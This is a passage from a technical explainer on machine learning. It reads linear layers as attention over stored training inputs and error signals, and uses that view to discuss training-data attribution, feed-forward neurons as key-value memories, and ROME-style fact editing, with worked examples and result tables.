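For one layer, the dual form needs the initial matrix and $(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\,T$ further numbers, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the layer's input and output. Irie and colleagues estimated the storage needed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With 300 billion training tokens, about 12,000 numbers per token and four bytes per number, the inputs to one self-attention layer take up about 14 petabytes (14 million gigabytes). They called this "huge, but not infeasible". The estimate leaves out the error signals, which they did not need for studying attention weights alone.

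More recent models train on far more text. Suppose a model close to the size of Llama 3 405B, with 125 blocks and vectors of 16,384 numbers, trains on 15 trillion tokens, and each number takes two bytes. For a single square matrix, such as the query projection, the keys and error signals take up about one exabyte, or one billion gigabytes, while the matrix itself takes up about 0.5 gigabytes. The dual form would need nearly two billion times as much storage as the matrix, and nearly two billion times as many multiplications for each query.

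The estimate for the whole model assumes the block with six linear layers from the background section, with a feed-forward layer that expands its input fourfold. Because some layers share their inputs, each token adds seven vectors' worth of keys per block and nine of error signals. That is 262,144 numbers per token in each block and about 33 million in all 125. Over 15 trillion tokens, the full list takes up about one zettabyte, or 1,000 exabytes. Models with other designs would give somewhat different totals, but those would also be hard to store.

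The training text is far smaller, at about 60 terabytes with four bytes per token. In principle, the text, the initial weights and the exact training procedure determine every pair. Irie and colleagues therefore suggest training the model once, computing the test queries, then training it again and keeping only summary statistics, such as the strongest matches. This doubles the training compute and works only if the second run repeats the first exactly. *Unrolling SGD* notes that two runs with the same data order and initial weights can end with different weights because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

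Saving the weights at intervals takes less storage, so Eichin and colleagues use a subset of training steps, which makes the sum approximate. If the developers saved neither the pairs nor enough to recompute them, the dual form of the finished model still exists mathematically, but nobody can write it down. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) raises the same objection to unlearning from logged updates, calling it impractical for large language models because developers must decide to keep the log before training begins.

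## What attention over training examples shows about real networks

The full list of pairs for a large language model is too large to store, but a small network's list fits on a disk. Irie and colleagues trained several small networks, saved every input that reached the linear layers they studied, and took the dot products of those inputs with test inputs. They trained their image classifiers with plain gradient descent, so the dual form holds exactly, without the changes Adam makes.

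### Attention in a digit classifier

One network was the digit classifier mentioned earlier, with 384,000 stored pairs per layer. It was trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and classified 97% of the test images correctly. The network had two hidden layers of 800 units each, and therefore three linear layers.

The strongest individual matches were poor predictors of the network's answer. For one correctly classified test image of a 6, some training images of a 0 had dot products at least as high as those of the best-matching 6s. One image of a 0 was often among the top three matches in different experiments, presumably because its pixels overlap with those of many other digits.

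The totals for each class were more informative. Irie and colleagues summed the attention weights of the training images in each class and checked how often the class with the largest total matched the network's answer or the true label. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Linear layer | Correct answers: match with output | Wrong answers: match with output | Wrong answers: match with true label |
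|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network was wrong, the totals matched its wrong answer about three times as often as the true label, so they carry information about the network's answer as well as the correct one. The figures for wrong answers come from only about 300 test images per run.

The first row is best read as a baseline, because the first layer's keys and queries are the images themselves, so its attention weights would be the same in an untrained network. Pixel overlap alone therefore matches the network's output on 75.1% of its correct answers and 49.5% of its wrong ones. By the last layer, training had raised both figures by about ten percentage points.

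Adding up the weights also discards a lot of detail. In the two later layers, the total for a class equals the dot product of the query with the sum of that class's stored inputs. This total measures how well the test image fits the class on average, so it doesn't show which training images affected the answer.

The totals also leave out the values. Suppose three training images of one class each have an attention weight of 2 and an error signal of size 0.01, while one image of another class has a weight of 1 and an error signal of size 0.5. The attention totals are 6 and 1, but the contributions to the output have sizes of at most 0.06 and 0.5. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying each weight by the length of its error signal, but found no consistent pattern. They suspected this was because the length doesn't reflect the signs of the error signal's entries.

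### Forgetting as interference

In further experiments, Irie and colleagues added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The two datasets shared ten outputs, so output 3 stood for both the digit 3 and a dress.

| Training | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only, 3,000 updates | 97% | Not applicable |
| Both together, 5,000 updates | 97% | 87% |
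| Digits for 3,000 updates, then clothing for 3,000 | 45% | 85% |

Researchers call a loss like the one in the last row catastrophic forgetting. In the dual form, however, every pair from the digits is still there. For a test image of a digit, a layer of the final network computes

$$Wq = W_0\,q + \sum_{\text{digits}} e_t\,(x_t\cdot q) + \sum_{\text{clothing}} e_t\,(x_t\cdot q).$$

In the first layer, $q$ is the image itself, so the first two terms are the same as before training on clothing, and the last sum accounts for the whole change in the layer's output. In later layers, $q$ also changes, because the earlier layers now turn the same image into a different vector.

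Removing the clothing terms from all three layers would restore the weights from the end of digit training, so accuracy on digits would return to 97%. This follows from the algebra. Deleting a pair generally differs from retraining without it, because later error signals depend on it. Here the clothing pairs came last, so deleting all of them is the same as stopping training after the digits.

The network cannot leave those terms out, since its matrices contain only the total. Irie and colleagues show the consequence with a clear image of a 1 that the final network classified as a 3. In the first layer, training images of the digit 1 and of dresses received high attention weights. By the last layer, dresses had the largest total attention weight of any class.

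This is the same crosstalk that limits a matrix written during inference, and a layer with one output is enough to reproduce it. Start from zero weights and train with a learning rate of 1 on the input $(1,0)$ with target 2. The weights become $(2,0)$. Now train on the input $(0.6,0.8)$ with target 0. The layer returns 1.2, so the error signal is $-1.2$ and the weights become $(1.28,-0.96)$. For the first input, the layer now returns

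$$2\cdot 1 + (-1.2)\cdot 0.6 = 1.28 .$$

The old pair still contributes 2, but the new pair subtracts 0.72. If the second input had been orthogonal to the first, the new pair would have subtracted nothing.

The layer can fit both examples exactly with the weights $(2,-1.5)$. Alternating between the examples would approach those weights, because each return to the first example produces an error signal that corrects some of the interference from the second. Joint training showed that the two-dataset network could also learn both datasets. Once training on digits stopped, no further error signals corrected the interference from clothing.

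High attention weights across the two datasets are therefore not enough to cause forgetting, since Irie and colleagues also found them in the jointly trained network. For a test picture of an ankle boot, which is clothing class 9, the top three matches in the last layer included MNIST digits, one of them a 9. The network could use a shared representation for boots and 9s because both required the same output. Whether an overlap helps or harms depends on the error signals, which the attention weights do not include.

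### Matching passages in a small language model

Irie and colleagues also trained two small recurrent language models (LSTMs). One predicted words in WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia articles, and the other predicted characters in a book of Aesop's fables. They stored the inputs to the linear layer inside the LSTM, which receives the current token and the network's state from the previous step. The keys are these inputs, so they contain some context as well as the token.

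In one example, the query came from the word "principal" in a sentence about a warship's role. The three strongest matches were the words "main", "secondary" and "primary", all in sentences about the weapons of other warships. A grammatically similar sentence about a Nina Simone song was not among the top matches. In the book of fables, a passage about a wolf running away as fast as his legs would carry him matched passages in which a hare, a stork and a mule also did something as fast as they could.

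These matches are plausible, but they come from only a handful of examples, with three matches each. Irie and colleagues did not measure how often the matched passages affected the next word. That effect also depends on the error signals.

Irie and colleagues note that even when developers have saved all the training inputs, attention weights show which inputs a layer combines but not how the network turns the combination into a meaningful output.

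### The error term in training-data attribution

Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's output. Many of them compare two gradients, that of the loss on a training example and that of the loss on a test example. For one linear layer and one token in each example, these gradients are the outer products $\delta_i x_i^\top$ and $\delta_q q^\top$. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results gives

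$$\sum_{a,b}(\delta_{i,a}\,x_{i,b})(\delta_{q,a}\,q_b) = (x_i\cdot q)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_q).$$

The first factor is the attention weight from the dual form. The second compares the error on the training example with the error on the test example. The dual form has no such term because it describes only a layer's output, not which changes to that output matter.

The two are closely related, however. In the dual form, the pair adds $e_i(x_i\cdot q)$ to the output. A small change to the output changes the test loss by approximately its dot product with $\delta_q$, and $e_i=-\eta\,\delta_i$. The pair therefore changes the test loss by about

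$$-\eta\,(x_i\cdot q)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_q).$$

A positive gradient product means that the pair lowers the test loss. For example, suppose the test loss depends only on the first of two outputs and falls as that output rises, with $\delta_q=(-1,0)$. One stored pair has an attention weight of 3 and the error signal $(0,0.5)$, so it adds $(0,1.5)$ to the output, which doesn't affect the loss. Another has a weight of only 1 and the error signal $(0.4,0)$, but it adds $(0.4,0)$ and lowers the loss by about 0.4.

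The choice of test-side term can change which training examples rank highest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of an internal activation's component along a direction $v$ that represents a concept, such as malicious behaviour. At the layer that produces this activation, $v$ takes the place of $\delta_q$.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples contained harmful or flawed answers. On three of the four, the concept scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 with scores from the usual test loss. The researchers then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. On all four datasets, removing examples by concept score reduced malicious answers more than removing them by test-loss score.

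Kowal and colleagues also tested a score that takes much less compute, the dot product of $v$ with a training example's activation. This is an attention weight with the concept as the query. On a real dataset of conversations, training on the 5% of examples that the dot product ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, and it lowered the score for malicious answers from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the same method sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples in a dataset of flawed mathematics solutions. Input similarity can be a useful filter when the concept is visible in the data, but it is less reliable when the data is only indirectly connected to the concept.

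### From one layer to a whole network

The gradient product also connects the dual form of a layer to an approximate result about whole networks, which Domingos (2020) stated in the title *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine's output is a weighted sum of similarities between an input and the training examples. The dual form of one layer is such a sum, with the dot product as the similarity.

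For a whole network with one output $f$, a gradient step on example $i$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If the step is small, the output for a test input $q$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\ell_i'\,\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(q)\big).$$

After training, the output equals the initial output plus the sum of these changes over the training examples. The similarity is now the dot product of two gradients. Each linear layer contributes its input similarity multiplied by a second similarity, which compares how the network's output depends on that layer for the two inputs.

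The result is approximate because a deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so a step of finite size changes the output by slightly more or less than a linear estimate. In a single linear layer with a fixed input, the output is linear in the weights and the sum is exact. The theorem by Eichin and colleagues for AdamW accounts for the nonlinearity by averaging the test gradients along each step.

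In 2022, Irie and colleagues called Domingos's result powerful but wrote that researchers had yet to investigate practical ways of using it. They chose the per-layer form because it needs no approximation, but the whole-network form also covers how training shaped the earlier layers, because its gradients pass through every layer.

### Recording the factors in large models

Two systems from September 2026 use the factorization to make attribution cheaper. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a software library that captures each linear layer's inputs and output gradients while a model trains. For training text $i$ and test text $j$, the gradient product is a sum over all pairs of token positions:

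$$\sum_t\sum_s \big(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_s^{(j)}\big)\big(\delta_t^{(i)}\cdot\delta_s^{(j)}\big).$$

The library can compute this from the vectors, or first add up the outer products and compare the resulting matrices. This is the same choice between a list of pairs and a matrix as in the lemma. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the vectors take up less space for texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. With vectors, the number of token comparisons grows with the product of the two text lengths, so matrices are usually faster for long texts. The library estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and picks the one that needs less. The choice does not change the scores apart from rounding.

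Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran the library on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. On the largest model, with the factors compressed to 64 numbers each, it scored 6.9 texts per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, one pass over a pretraining dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take about 135 years, so researchers would need far more hardware or would have to score a much smaller sample.

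The researchers measured accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each pretrained model for 16 more updates on 512 short texts from Wikipedia. They repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different text each time, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 other texts. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

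| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.845 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled entries | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| EK-FAC, full factors | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, compressed factors | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |

AdamW-influence follows the effect of each example through the later training steps. It is the deep-network counterpart of the product that gave the effect of leaving out an example in a single linear layer. EK-FAC instead uses the finished model and adjusts the gradient product for the curvature of the loss. AdamW-influence gave better results, which suggests that later updates matter even in a run of 16 steps. The comparison did not include the plain gradient product, so it does not show how accurate that product is.

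The curvature adjustment keeps the two factors separate. In K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, the score for one pair of tokens is

$$\big(x_i^\top A^{-1}q\big)\,\big(\delta_i^\top G^{-1}\delta_q\big),$$

where $A$ sums the outer products of the inputs with themselves and $G$ does the same for the output gradients. The inverse of $A$ makes the correction that distinguishes a least-squares memory from plain linear attention, and it gives less weight to directions that many training inputs share.

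*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) also records the factors during training, compresses them with random projections and collects the statistics for $A$ and $G$ in the same pass. The tests used fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the stored pairs describe the added matrices and contain nothing from the model's original training. The recording and processing increased training time by 2.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

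The evidence on accuracy comes from much smaller models. Nautiyal retrained a small transformer on many random subsets of its data and compared the actual outputs with the predicted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.641, versus 0.586 for the compressed gradient product without the curvature adjustment. In a fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters, no method achieved a correlation above about 0.07, but the retraining results were too noisy to distinguish between the methods. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model depends very little on any single fine-tuning example.

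The dual form uses error signals from during training, while most attribution methods recompute the gradients on the finished model, when the errors on well-learned examples have become small. In one experiment, Nautiyal compared the two approaches on a fine-tuned GPT-2. Gradient products that used the sums recorded during training had a correlation of 0.087 with the retraining results, compared with 0.031 for gradients from the finished model. We would expect a difference in this direction if the training record contains extra information, but the experiment was a single run and the difference was within its margin of error.

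### Decomposing an output or predicting the result of retraining

The terms of the dual form add up to the layer's output, but in general they do not predict what the output would be after retraining without an example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define attribution as predicting that retrained output. They give every training example a weight, 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is left out. They then differentiate the final output with respect to these weights by working backwards through the whole training run.

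The two-example layer from the previous section shows how this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights on its two training examples. Following both training steps gives the output for the test input $(1,2)$ as

$$f(a,b)=a+4.5\,b-1.5\,ab .$$

With both weights equal to 1, the output is 4, and its derivative with respect to the weight is $-0.5$ for the first example and 3 for the second. Subtracting each derivative from 4 correctly predicts the exact output without that example, which is 4.5 without the first and 1 without the second. In the dual form, the two examples' shares of the same output were 1 and 3.

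But the derivatives do not add up to the output, and they become less accurate as more data is removed. With both examples removed, they predict an output of $4+0.5-3=1.5$, but the untrained layer returns 0. The error comes from the term $-1.5\,ab$, which represents the first example's effect on the second example's error signal.

The same pattern appears in larger networks. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Predictions got worse as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

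These results require retraining with the same initial weights and the same data order, because otherwise two runs on identical data can give different models. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivatives. Many standard training procedures must be modified to meet this condition. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each test example.

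Results also depend on the test. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested MAGIC on GPT-2 in an experiment where each retraining run left out a single text instead of a random 1% of the data. Its correlation was 0.833, slightly below AdamW-influence's 0.845. MAGIC ran out of memory on the two larger models.

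## The transformer feed-forward layer read by neuron and by training example

A feed-forward layer contains two linear layers, and each has its own dual form as attention over training examples. Researchers also describe the whole layer as attention over its neurons rather than over training examples, with each neuron's weights providing one key and one value. Both descriptions use the terms "key", "value" and "memory", so readers can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

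### One key and one value per neuron

Leave out the biases and write $f$ for the nonlinear function between the two matrices. Call row $i$ of $W_1$ the vector $k_i$, and column $i$ of $W_2$ the vector $v_i$. Then

$$W_2\, f(W_1 x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\, f(k_i\cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ is the $i$-th entry of the hidden vector $f(W_1x)$, and its activation is the weight on $v_i$. The formula differs from unnormalized linear attention only in the function $f$, which replaces the softmax of ordinary attention. The $m$ key-value pairs are the same for every prompt, where $m$ is the width of the hidden layer.

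Vaswani and colleagues pointed this out in an appendix to an early version of their transformer paper. They also replaced the feed-forward layers of a translation model with attention over trained keys and values, keeping the number of parameters the same. Two such models scored 25.5 and 25.9 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 25.8 for the original.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, went further and merged the two kinds of layer. They removed the feed-forward layer and added trained key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, to the pairs that attention computes from the prompt. One softmax covers both, so more weight on a trained pair leaves less for the pairs from the prompt. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their large model, with 114 million parameters, matched a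 transformer with 209 million. Without the persistent vectors, the model did poorly.

These experiments show that attention over trained vectors can replace a feed-forward layer, but they do not establish what the neurons of an ordinary transformer store.

### What the neurons respond to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on WikiText-103. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, ran every sentence of the training data through the trained model, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

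Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial. For example, the texts for one neuron in the first layer all ended in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the patterns more often concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows. But a pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 texts to count, and the strongest activations may not represent the many weaker ones.

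To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output embedding matrix, which normally turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the highest-scoring token matched the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. It almost never did in the first ten layers. From layer 11 upwards, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

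The layer's output is usually a blend of many neurons' contributions, and one neuron rarely determines it. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token matched no individual neuron's top token. When there was a match, the token was often a common word such as "the", or the text was very short.

### Tests on later models

Most current models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, each computed from its own dot product with the input, so each neuron has two key vectors and one value vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons of this kind, in models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to split a layer's output into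 features, few of which are active at once.

In an automatic measure, a language model summarized the texts that activate a feature, then used the summary to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. A perfect score is 1. An annotator also judged 50 features of each kind by hand. The table gives the results for a middle layer.

| Features | Score, Gemma-2-2B | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | No clear pattern, Gemma-2-2B |
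|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 36 of 50 |
| Only the ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 | 32 of 50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 | 35 of 50 |
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.656 | Not judged |

The neurons did almost as well as the autoencoders, but neither did well. The annotator, one of the researchers, found no clear pattern in about 70% of the neurons, whereas the students in the earlier study had found one in all of theirs. The studies used different models and criteria, so this does not necessarily mean that newer models are harder to interpret. The score for untrained neurons also shows that most of the automatic score does not depend on anything the network learned.

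*Prompt the Unseen* (2025) applies the method to a model that processes images as well as text, and reports that neurons there respond to recognizable visual content. *MemoryLLM* (2026) objects that the input to a middle layer mixes earlier attention and feed-forward outputs, which makes it hard to map a key back to particular tokens. It proposes a new design in which the feed-forward layers do not read this mixture, so the possible queries form a finite list.

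In a stronger version of the neuron reading, a few neurons store a whole fact. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLPs are Hebbians* that this would waste most of the layer's capacity. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, each neuron has 2,048 weights, so storing one fact per neuron would take 2,048 parameters per fact. But language models seem to store facts at close to the best possible rate, at which the number of facts grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, regardless of vector length.

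Garcia and colleagues constructed a layer that achieves this rate when keys and values point in random directions. Its two key matrices are random, and its value matrix is a plain sum of outer products, one for each fact, between the fact's value and the whole vector of activations that its key produces. Every fact is therefore spread over all the neurons. This proves that such storage is possible, though a trained model may achieve it differently.

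### How the two dual forms nest

The neuron reading starts from the finished weights, while the dual form shows how training produced them. For each training input $x_t$, let $h_t=f(W_1x_t)$ be the hidden vector at that step, and let $r_t$ and $e_t$ be the error signals at the outputs of $W_1$ and $W_2$. Under plain gradient descent,

$$W_1 = W_1^{(0)}+\sum_t r_t x_t^\top, \qquad W_2 = W_2^{(0)}+\sum_t e_t h_t^\top .$$

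Row $i$ of the first equation and column $i$ of the second give the key and value of neuron $i$:

$$k_i = k_i^{(0)}+\sum_t r_{t,i}\,x_t, \qquad v_i = v_i^{(0)}+\sum_t h_{t,i}\,e_t .$$

Each key is its initialization plus a weighted sum of training inputs. Each value is its initialization plus a sum of error signals, each weighted by how active the neuron was on the corresponding training input.

Backpropagation links the two sums. With ReLU, $r_{t,i}$ equals $e_t\cdot v_i$ if the neuron is active on $x_t$ and zero otherwise, where $v_i$ is the neuron's value at that step. An example on which the neuron is inactive therefore changes neither its key nor its value. When the neuron is active, its key moves towards $x_t$ if its value points in a direction that would reduce the error, and away from $x_t$ if that direction would increase the error.

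Take two neurons with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and with the single numbers 1 and $-1$ as values. On the input $(1,2)$ the activations are 1 and 2, so the output is $1-2=-1$. Suppose the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.05. The error signal at the output is then $0.05\times 2=0.1$. The values become $1+0.1\times1=1.1$ and $-1+0.1\times2=-0.8$, and the keys become

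$$(1,0)+0.1\,(1,2)=(1.1,\,0.2), \qquad (0,1)-0.1\,(1,2)=(-0.1,\,0.8).$$

On the same input both activations are now 1.5, and the output is $1.5\times1.1-1.5\times0.8=0.45$.

For a new input $q$, the layer computes

$$h(q)=f\Big(W_1^{(0)}q+\sum_t r_t\,(x_t\cdot q)\Big), \qquad \text{output}=W_2^{(0)}h(q)+\sum_s e_s\,\big(h_s\cdot h(q)\big).$$

The layer first attends over its training inputs, applies $f$ to the result, and then uses the new vector as the query to attend over past hidden vectors. Without $f$, the two sums would merge into one, because $W_2W_1q$ equals $W_2W_1^{(0)}q+\sum_t(W_2r_t)(x_t\cdot q)$. This is ordinary attention over training inputs, with $W_2r_t$ as the values.

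Because $f$ is nonlinear, we can't apply it to each training example's contribution separately and add the results. Suppose one training input adds 1 to what a neuron receives and another adds $-3$. Applying ReLU to each gives 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but applying it to their total of $-2$ gives 0. For any one query, we can still write the output as a sum over training examples by keeping only the neurons active on that query. But which neurons are active depends on the query and on all the training examples together, so the value attached to each example changes from query to query.

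Garcia and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. For $F$ inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, let $\phi(x)$ be the hidden vector and $C_F$ the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. If $C_F$ has an inverse, the layer's output for every $q$ is exactly

$$\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,\big(\phi(x_i)^\top C_F^{-1}\phi(q)\big),$$

which is one attention sum over examples. The proof takes a single line. Each $y_i$ is $W_2\phi(x_i)$, so the sum is $W_2C_FC_F^{-1}\phi(q)$, and the two middle factors cancel. But the values here are the finished layer's own outputs, and $\phi$ already contains the finished $W_1$. The proof also works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including random vectors that the model never met in training. So the theorem is useful for studying capacity, but it does not identify the examples that shaped the layer.

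### What a neuron responds to and where its weights came from

Geva and colleagues found each neuron's triggers by running training texts through the finished model. Any other large collection of texts would have served, so the method does not identify the examples that formed the neuron. Irie and colleagues note that this differs from the dual form, which requires the inputs and error signals recorded during training.

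The two methods can give different answers. In the two-neuron example, the training input $(1,2)$ changed both keys by equal amounts in opposite directions, raising the first neuron's activation on that input from 1 to 1.5 and lowering the second's from 2 to 1.5. A list of trigger texts ranks inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron now, so an example that pushed a key away from itself tends to drop down the list, even though it helped form the key. A text can also be a strong trigger without having contributed anything to the key, for instance if the model already predicted it well.

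We can tell when a neuron becomes active, and which tokens its value favours, from the trained weights and some text. To find out which examples produced those weights, we need the training record. The dual form then shows what each example added to the weights, but not what would have happened if we had trained without that example.

### Two levels of retrieval in attention

Self-attention, as Irie and colleagues pointed out, retrieves first from the training data and then from the prompt. The dual form of the key projection shows the first level. For token $n$ of a prompt, with vector $z_n$,

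$$W^Kz_n=W^K_{(0)}z_n+\sum_t e^K_t\,(x_t\cdot z_n),$$

where $e^K_t$ is the error signal that the key projection received for training input $x_t$. Queries and values have the same form, with error signals of their own.

Apart from the terms with initial weights, the score between a query token $z_m$ and a key token $z_n$ is

$$\sum_s\sum_t \big(e^Q_s\cdot e^K_t\big)\,(x_s\cdot z_m)\,(x_t\cdot z_n).$$

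Every pair of training inputs contributes to how well two words in a prompt match. Even a name the model has never seen gets its key, query and value from sums over training examples. A feed-forward layer also retrieves twice, but both times from a list formed in training.

### Reading a gradient as words

The outer-product form also helps interpret what a single training step writes. For one token, the update to $W_1$ is $r_tx_t^\top$ and the update to $W_2$ is $e_th_t^\top$. The vectors $x_t$ and $e_t$ have the same dimension as a token's vector, so we can multiply them by the output embedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens, as Geva and colleagues did with values. The vectors $r_t$ and $h_t$ have one entry per neuron, which determines how much of $x_t$ and $e_t$, respectively, the update adds to that neuron's weights.

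In *Backward Lens*, Katz and colleagues (2024) used this to translate gradients into vocabulary tokens. They describe learning in a feed-forward layer as an "imprint", in which the update to $W_1$ adds the input to the neurons' keys or subtracts it, and a "shift", in which the update to $W_2$ moves the layer's output towards the target.

Near the end of the network, the algebra shows why the error signal is readable. Let $u_w$ be the output embedding of token $w$ and $p_w$ the probability that the model gives it. For the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, the error signal at the final vector is

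$$e=\eta\,\Big(u_{\text{target}}-\sum_w p_w\,u_w\Big).$$

If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the error signal contains 0.8 of the embedding of "Paris", minus smaller shares of the embeddings of the other tokens the model gave probability to. The last feed-forward layer receives this signal, apart from the effect of a final normalization step. A neuron in that layer that is active after a certain pattern therefore accumulates the embeddings of the tokens that follow the pattern in training. This would explain why values in upper layers predict the next token more often than chance. In lower layers the error signal has passed back through many other weights, and the output embeddings may no longer be suitable for interpreting it.

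### Writing one fact into a trained layer

If training stores associations as outer products, it should be possible to add one by hand. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated $W_2$ in a middle layer as a linear memory keyed by the whole hidden vector $h$ rather than by any one neuron's key. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of knowledge editing, offers some support for this treatment. In its toy model, prompts that led to the same answer had similar hidden vectors and similar outputs.

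To change a fact about Canada, ROME takes the hidden vector $k_*$ that the layer produces at the last token of "Canada". It then searches by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and edits the matrix to return $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

$C$ is the sum of the outer products $hh^\top$ of hidden vectors from a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The formula gives the change that achieves this with the smallest total squared effect on the sampled vectors. If $C$ is a multiple of the identity, the formula becomes a full-strength delta write.

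For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $k_*=(1,1)$ and $v_*=(2,1)$, so the error to correct is $(1,0)$. Suppose the first direction is more common in ordinary text, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. A delta write adds 0.5 to both entries in the top row of $W$, whereas ROME adds 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second. Compared with the delta write, ROME therefore changes the output less than half as much for an input along the common direction, and more for an input along the rare one.

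This protects the sampled text on average, but not any particular fact. For another hidden vector $h$, the output changes by $v_*-Wk_*$ multiplied by $k_*^\top C^{-1}h/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. This is crosstalk again, and each further edit adds more. Garcia and colleagues tested this in a proof of concept, with a score that rewards correct edits and penalizes changes to other facts. When they edited 10% of the facts, the score of earlier state-of-the-art editors fell as low as about 30%. Replacing the entire feed-forward layer with one constructed for the new set of facts gave a nearly perfect score.

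An edit can also fail by changing too little. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether edits carry over to equivalent statements. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what a dentist treats, "toothache" and "tooth pain" should give the same result. The editing method ROME failed both tests. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of rephrased prompts but only about 50% of questions about an edit's consequences, such as which city a person's newly assigned university is in.

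They conclude that the key-value account of facts is "at best, an oversimplification" and that these layers store patterns of token use, which do not amount to knowledge. Their results are good evidence that such an edit does not change a belief in any ordinary sense. But a key-value memory would be expected to fail the reversal test, because the edit changes the output for the hidden vector of "Canada", and "Rome" produces a different hidden vector. The synonym test shows that the keys depend on wording as well as meaning.

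Edits also have to work when the query differs slightly from the stored key. Garcia and colleagues inserted fact-storing layers into a small transformer whose attention had to find one relevant token among irrelevant ones. A layer could return the right answer for every exact key and still fail in the full model, because attention supplied only an approximate key. Accuracy became high only once the right value scored clearly higher than the others. An edit that satisfies $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ exactly may therefore fail in a new sentence, where the hidden vector for "Canada" is close to $k_*$ but not equal to it.

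## Whether the effect of a prompt can be written as a change of weights

ROME edits a feed-forward matrix so that the model answers as if it had learned a new fact in training. A prompt that states the fact can lead to the same answer without changing any trained weight. We can ask which change of weights, if any, would have exactly the same effect as the prompt. The answer depends on whether one change has to work for every later token or only for one.

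### One matrix for every later token

In a single linear-attention layer, one change works for all of them. Let $F=\sum_t v_tk_t^\top$ be the fast weight matrix that the prompt has written by the time it ends. For any later query $q$, the layer returns

$$Fq+\sum_{\text{later tokens}} v_t\,(k_t\cdot q).$$

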